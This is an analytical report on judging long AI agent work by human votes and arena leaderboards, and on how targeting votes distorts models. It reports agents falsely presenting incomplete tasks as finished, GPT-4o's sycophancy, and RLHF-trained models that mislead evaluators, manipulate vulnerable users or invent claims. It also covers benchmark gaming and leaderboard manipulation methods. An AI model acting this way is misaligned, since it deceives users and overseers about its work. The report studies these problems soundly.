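People now give language models jobs whose results take hours to check, whereas an expert can read a research proposal in a few minutes. Arena (2026) reported on one week of its Agent Mode, in which agents (models that work through a task with tools such as web search and a command line) wrote roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session. In 8% of sessions, the last turn had at least a million tokens of input, or roughly 750,000 words. Someone who votes on work like this has to rely on a summary, a quick trial or the look of the finished files.

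### Data science reports

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on complete data analyses. A user uploads a data set with a request and picks one model, and the site adds a second. Both models write and run code, draw charts and produce a report. The user then votes blind between the two results. The reports averaged 13 pages and about 3,200 words.

In 1,751 comparisons, users also ticked one or more reasons for their choice. They ticked "more complete" in 61% of these, "more accurate" in 48%, "better charts" in 32%, "better code" in 18% and "faster" in 11%.

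The researchers also measured nine features of each analysis and its report, and added them to a formula much like the one used for style control. The table shows how often the analysis with more of a feature won, and how much the odds of winning rose with each additional standard deviation of that feature. The odds columns control for which models competed. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

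| Feature | Win rate | Odds, tested alone | Odds, all nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | +51% | +68% |
| Running time | 69.3% | +83% | +59% |
| Tables | 68.7% | +68% | +58% |
| Files produced | 67.2% | +48% | +24% |
| Tool calls | 64.1% | +48% | +8%* |
| Model turns | 62.4% | +51% | −1%* |
| Tokens used | 49.7% | +56% | −6%* |
| Words | 68.3% | +28% | −19%* |
| Pages | 50.4% | +31% | −27%* |

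A 68% rise in the odds moves the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 63%. Longer text gave no additional advantage once the formula accounted for figures and tables. On Arena's chat leaderboard, by contrast, length had the strongest effect of any presentation feature. People may skim the prose of a 13-page report to look for the results.

These results suggest that users mainly judged the document. Figures and tables are easy to notice when skimming a report. The number of tool calls, which better reflects the work behind the report, made no clear difference of its own. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured the outputs and not which parts users read. A table may also contain exactly the result the user needed. Some users seem to have looked at the methods too. In a task on housing prices, the explanation for the vote mentioned regression diagnostics and five-fold cross-validation,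 which tests a model on data not used to fit it.

The advantage of longer running times may come from the model running more checks, or from users taking the wait as a sign of care, as Scale AI suggested about slow chat answers. Impatient users may also be missing from the votes. When users stopped a run after the other analysis had finished, 81% of the stops came within ten minutes.

Three automated judges reviewed 500 of the comparisons and agreed with the users 66% to 67% of the time. In this sample, users picked the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the judges 56.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that people care more about visual presentation than the judges do. But across all the votes, the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time, close to the judges' rate. A random sample of 500 would almost never differ from the full data by 12 points, so this sample may be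 unusual, and the gap between users and judges may not hold beyond it.

In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other had better methods. Users chose the report with better methods in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the judges chose it in 25 to 29. One pair concerned survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death. Two judges praised one report for handling cases where the event had not yet happened, and for not treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. The user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

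This result is worrying because it suggests that a good-looking report can beat a sounder one, but the evidence is weak. With only 37 pairs, the 95% interval for the users' rate runs from about 26% to 56%. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so it is unsurprising that they usually voted for it. A statistician would have to check the analyses to show how often the users were wrong.

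### Replays of an agent at work

Some agents operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena where two such agents carry out a user's task at the same time on identical virtual desktops. Voters watch replays of both, inspect the final results and vote much as they would on Arena. The site sends a random share of the comparisons to three voters to measure how often people agree. The paper explains the design with simulations and invented examples, so it provides no evidence about how people vote.

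In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do report results from a similar site. They kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents, mostly built on models from 2024 and 2025. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were paid participants. Users wrote their own tasks, watched recordings of two anonymous agents, chose the better one and marked whether each had completed the task correctly.

Agents that completed more tasks generally won more votes. Claude Sonnet 4 had a rating of 1167 and a success rate of 52%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 829 and a success rate of 12%. When both agents succeeded, users did not consistently prefer the one that was faster or took fewer steps. However, the same person voted and marked whether each result was correct, so a user who liked an agent's approach may also have marked its result more generously.

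Wang and colleagues checked the labels by having three other people review 100 of the recordings. Agreement was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference, on a scale that works like kappa. People therefore judged success fairly consistently, although they could all have missed the same mistake.

Voters also cared about how an agent worked. Some preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request, made partial progress or tried to correct itself. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This makes sense when a short request leaves out a file name or a preference, but the win rates may also reflect differences between tasks that prompt questions and tasks that don't.

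Recordings can leave out important parts of the work. CoAct-1, an agent that can run code as well as click, completed 60.1% of tasks on an automatically scored benchmark, but users marked only 41.8% of its work as correct. The two rates come from different tasks, and CoAct-1 had only 110 votes. Wang and colleagues found that it often chose the wrong tool for everyday tasks, and that some of the resulting errors were invisible in the replay. A voter watching the screen cannot see why a hidden command failed, and may not notice that it failed.

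### Comparisons by professionals

Paying experts to spend more time on each comparison can improve votes on long work. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), did this with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared models' outputs with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. They did this for 220 tasks, which would take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

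Each comparison took more than an hour, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, since the experts considered style and layout as well as correctness. The comparisons were also not completely blind, because Grok's outputs sometimes included its name and some models had recognisable writing styles.

The experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on following instructions and calculating correctly. According to the experts' written reasons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. The researchers assigned at most one main reason to each loss, so these categories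 are simplified.

Black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring layout faults. The researchers then told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers had also told the model to check that it had done what the task asked, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

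A preference vote doesn't show how bad the losing output was, so a ranking based on votes would count a slightly dull report and a dangerous one as one loss each. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's output was better than the professional's. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work.

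### Whether a client would accept the work

Votes between two models also don't show whether either output is usable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether outputs were acceptable, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. On average, the projects had taken professionals 29 hours and cost $633.

Evaluators compare an agent's files with the professional's and decide whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

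In October 2025, Manus had the highest pass rate of six agents, at 2.5% of the projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.8%. In direct comparisons between agents, Manus had a rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, which implies that evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. The difference in ratings does not show that both agents failed nearly every project.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a project, but only 56.9% of the time when they compared two agents' outputs and could call them equal. Nearly every output failed in 2025, so the higher figure doesn't show that acceptance is the more reliable judgement. Two people who each accepted 3% of outputs at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

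Many of the early failures were also easy to spot. About 36% of the outputs were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and the failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, which is enough to notice a missing file but may not be enough to find a wrong measurement in a complete set of building plans.

### Ranking agents without pairwise votes

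In June 2026 Arena began ranking agents without asking users to compare them. Each user works with one agent, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and the site picks the main model at random. It doesn't reveal which model it picked, even after the user gives feedback.

Random assignment prevents a common problem. If users chose the models themselves, they might give the hardest tasks to the best ones, which would then fail more often. When the site chooses, every model should get a similar mix of tasks and users. Arena can therefore estimate the effect of using a model roughly as follows:

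effect of model A = average result in A's sessions − average result across all models

If users approved 70% of A's tasks and the average for all models was 62%, A's effect on approval would be +8 percentage points. The June ranking averaged the effects on five signals, which Arena has since revised:

| Signal in June | What it measured | Status in November | Depends on the user's opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
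| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | Renamed task completion | Yes |
| Praise against complaint | Whether the user praised the work more often than they complained | Kept | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Now also rewards work that needs no correction | Yes |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed to get past an error | Replaced by bash reliability, the rate of failed commands | No |
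| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | No longer in the index | No |

According to Arena's help page (2026), updated on 18 November, the four remaining signals have equal weight, so the share of the score that depends on users' opinions has risen from three fifths to three quarters. The ranking no longer uses pairwise votes, but most of it still measures whether people are satisfied.

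The revisions fixed problems that Arena described in its changelog. The old steerability score gave agents that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit for fixing them. The old bash score ignored sessions without errors and counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure. A language model now decides which commands failed because of the agent's own mistake, so the bash score depends on an automated judge rather than the user's opinion.

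Random assignment cannot correct for differences in who gives feedback. Suppose users of a weak agent often leave without clicking anything, while users of a strong one stay and approve the result. Many of the weak agent's failures would then be missing from its task completion score. The site may also switch to another model during a session if a response is likely to fail, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the first model.

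Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Arena found that agents sometimes leave out part of a task and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may click "approve" and raise the agent's task completion score. Arena tracks false claims of completion in a separate Alignment Index, but these claims don't directly lower an agent's score in the main index.

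This problem matters more as agents work for longer. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led on 22 November with 1,487 points, 107 more than the second-place model. Half of its tasks took an hour or more. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 came second to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, by 1,338 points to 1,346. Its overall lead therefore came from the other signals, and a user who mainly wants finished work might reasonably choose Sonnet 5.5.

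### Preference and productivity

The most useful test would measure whether people work better with the model they prefer. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this from their experts' votes. They imagined a professional who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task again if the draft isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task alone

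Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes and beat the professional's version 39% of the time. If a professional reviews GPT-5's work first and does the task alone when that work loses, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so using it this way would add about an hour. With these review times, a model has to win more than about 27% of comparisons to save time.

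The calculation is helpful because it includes the work of checking outputs, which arena ratings don't measure. But it assumes that a preferred output is ready to use and that a professional would throw away everything else. Many of GPT-5's losing outputs were usable, so the estimate may understate the savings. It also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. The researchers didn't time anyone doing the tasks with a model's help.

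*RealHumanEval* (2024), an older experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, measured people's work directly by having programmers solve coding tasks with help from different language models. Models with higher benchmark scores generally made the programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the difference in scores. But the programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance, possibly because a suggestion can seem helpful at first and still take a long time to correct. The models in that study are now far out of date, and they offered short suggestions and chat answers that programmers could check as they worked. An agent that works alone for an hour gives its user fewer chances to notice a mistake before approving the result.

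## What happens when developers aim for votes

Developers can use votes to build a model as well as to measure a finished one. They can test several versions on an arena and release the one that wins most often, or train a model directly on people's approval. Both methods are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, for example, agents trained their models on votes, and the models' gains with voters were unrelated to their gains on benchmarks.

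### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, in early April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Llama 4*, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 points on LMArena. The downloadable version was different. The German news site heise noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Meta had labelled the arena entry as experimental but had not said that the score didn't apply to the free model.

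The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on raw votes and fifth with style control. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

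The customisation and the two ranks are well documented, but the reason for the gap is partly a guess. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting alone probably don't explain the 30-place gap. The experimental version's cheerful tone may have helped it, since LMArena's later adjustment for tone also lowered its rank. The released version may simply have given worse answers. Ranks also exaggerate the difference, because many models in the middle of the list had almost the same score. The released model did fairly well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time.

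According to heise, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena promised to tighten the rules. Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

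### Keeping the best of several versions

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March. The site let developers enter unreleased models under codenames, see the results and withdraw any version they didn't want to publish. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.)

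Withdrawing the lower-scoring versions inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Some of the measured ratings will be above 1200 and some below by chance, and the developer keeps the highest. The table shows how far the highest rating exceeds the average for different spreads of ratings, assuming a normal distribution.

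| Versions tested | Standard deviation of 5 points | 27 points | 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | +15 | +37 |
| 10 | +8 | +42 | +100 |
| 20 | +9 | +50 | +121 |
| 50 | +11 | +61 | +146 |

Singh and colleagues ran a similar simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. These figures imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so the paper doesn't give a consistent estimate. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

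Arena's figure is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a third of them without a winner, a rating has a standard error of about 5 points. A larger spread is plausible only if voters really like some versions more than others. In that case, much of the gain is real, because the chosen version would keep winning more votes.

The researchers also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

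Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was due to chance. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who keeps only the higher score benefits from chance. One pair of copies can't show how large that benefit usually is. However, each rating had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, which implies that keeping the higher-scoring of two copies would gain about 6 points on average.

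### What fresh votes can correct

Arena's main defence was that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. The luck that raised the early score doesn't affect the new votes, so the inflation fades. If the site counts all votes equally, an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 after 2,000 new votes, and to about 1 after 27,000. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The current rules extend the mark to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, but they require only "enough fresh votes", without specifying a number.

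New votes can't correct for a version that wins because it suits voters' tastes. If a developer tries 27 versions with different tones and layouts, the favourite will probably win again in a new vote. Arena sees this as a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". It is a benefit when voters prefer the version because it makes fewer mistakes. But the developer learns more about the site's visitors than about how to write the tenant a better letter if the version wins by using more emoji.

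Some other disputes were about definitions. Arena rejected the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the site's data and put the figure at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had separated fully open models (8.9%) from models whose weights anyone can download (29.7%), for a total of 38.6%. Arena also pointed out that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could enter private versions, and that Cohere itself had tested nine.

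Nobody outside the companies and Arena has seen the scores of the withdrawn versions, so the paper doesn't show how much Meta or Google gained. The researchers suspect that private testing had gone on for longer, partly because Google took first place on 14 November 2024 and again with another version a week later. This is reasonable, though two planned releases would look the same.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, for example three. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote on each leading model with the number of versions tested and their scores. Arena still allows several private versions and shares their results only with the developer. The footnote would take little work and would let readers judge how much selection raised a score.

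### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

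OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update included several other changes, some of which made better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the users' ratings had probably made the problem worse.

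Three kinds of check failed to stop the release. Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results.

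A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it isn't a preference vote, but it too is given before the user knows how the advice will turn out. A tenant who asks about withholding rent may enjoy being told the decision is brave, and click thumbs-up weeks before the landlord goes to court. In its first statement, which Willison quoted, OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

The failure of user approval as a check is well documented. OpenAI's early assessment is that it also caused the flattery, but the company did not report a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal. Earlier research suggests that preference data has mixed effects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers selected answers with a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The selected answers gave more flattering feedback on users' arguments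 but were less likely to adopt or repeat users' mistakes.

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to the impressions of expert testers.

### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that score highly with a stand-in for human judges. One task was to answer a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other was to write a short program.

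The researchers used three stand-ins for human approval. Two were reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The third, for programming, was an automated check that ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, because people who reviewed code had mostly tried a few simple cases. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

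| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the reward model trained on judgements of arguments, people were wrong about 58.5% of the reading questions after training, which is worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed all the tests the judges wrote.

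A later attempt to reproduce part of this result failed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer, and that the reward models did not receive the passages at all. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not check its answers, so training could only reward how convincing its arguments sounded.

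The critics repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the short passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in their copy of the original experiment, so the short passages are not the whole explanation.

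*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who stood by their claim that the model had learned to mislead without anyone intending it. They argued that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates a person having no time to check a long document.

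The critics have the better case about ordinary training, since a developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. But they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, so it is unknown whether people would also accept more of the repaired model's remaining wrong answers. The original result still describes what can happen when neither the model nor the judge can check the facts. A tenant reading a confident claim about housing law may be about as unable to check it as that reward model was.

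The critics don't dispute the general danger, and one of them had demonstrated it himself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem.

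*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which models were rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. When the listeners were set up to be stubborn, the models went from inventing about one claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. They also invented more claims in conversations about nutrition and house viewings, which were not part of the training. Few developers would train a chatbot this way, so the result shows that rewarding persuasion can lead models to invent more claims, but not how large the effect usually is.

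### Coordinated attempts to move a ranking

People can also change a model's rank without changing the model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using about 100,000 past Arena votes on 55 models. The simulated organised groups voted to help a chosen model, sent the kinds of requests it handled unusually well, or entered extra models that made its rivals look worse.

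| Method | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Coordinated votes | 20 places |
| Selected requests | 15 places |
| Extra model entries | 15 places |
| Selected requests and extra entries together | 45 places |

The 45-place rise is an extreme case, and only nine models rose by more than ten places under the combined method. Models moved most easily when many rivals had slightly higher scores. Extra entries can change a model's rank because the ratings follow the Borda count, in which a third model can change the order of two others. Entries made without any intent to manipulate the ranking have the same effect on a smaller scale. In the real data, the presence of one family of models moved others by up to four places.

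The researchers did not try any of these methods on a live site, for ethical reasons, and did not report that anyone had. Coordinated voting and selected requests required adding up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the data. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so Arena's text ranking, which has over 5 million votes, would require about 500,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are much more vulnerable.

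Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering coordinated votes by blocking bots, requiring verified accounts, and looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. They also suggest stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. These measures would make manipulation harder, but a large group that cheats only occasionally would be difficult to detect. Verified accounts might also put off some honest voters.

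Selected requests are harder to police because every vote may be sincere. If someone asks only questions in Hungarian and honestly picks the better answer, no single vote looks suspicious. The researchers propose grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of one kind can't dominate. The site would still have to decide which groups matter, since requests can be divided in many ways besides language.

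Against extra entries, a site can limit how many similar models a developer submits. It can also give less weight to wins by models near the bottom of the ranking:

weight of a win = (1 − β) + β / r

Here r is the winning model's rank, based on its record against other models, and β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0 all wins count equally, and at β = 1 a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the leader. With the correction, the largest rise from extra entries fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible rise increased from 2.74 to 2.81. The correction also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, so it would need more testing before a site adopted it.

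### Fixed tests as targets

Developers can also aim for automated tests. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model on two easy tests rather than on votes, and it learned to write programs that passed simple checks. In one example, its program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

Singh and colleagues found that training on data from Chatbot Arena raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that this was not evidence about its live ranking, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests scored by an automated judge. The objection is fair, but the experiment does show how a developer can prepare for a fixed test.

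Keeping the best of several versions can also inflate a benchmark score. Suppose ten versions of a model would each answer half of all contest problems correctly. On an exam with 30 problems, the best of the ten would score about 64% on average, if their results varied independently. Running the same exam again would not necessarily correct this, because the version may know more about those 30 problems. An arena has an advantage here because new users bring new requests.

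Fixed tests can also leak, as SWE-bench Verified did. The Decoder reported that critics accused Meta of training on test questions when Llama 4 launched, and that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it. Outsiders could not easily check, because the training data were not public. The arena dispute was easier to settle because LMArena could publish the answers and test the released model.

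By 2026, developers had found that some models could score well by exploiting a benchmark's rules without having the ability it was meant to measure, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena argued in its October funding announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model can detect that it is being tested. Arena sells an alternative, but a model might also learn to detect an arena, where many conversations consist of one short request from a stranger.

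When developers train to a benchmark, its owner can write new questions and keep them secret, but an arena can't easily change its visitors' tastes and blind spots. Training for approval can also harm people who have never looked at a ranking. GPT-4o's flattery reached such people, whereas a model that has memorised test answers mainly misleads those who read its scores.
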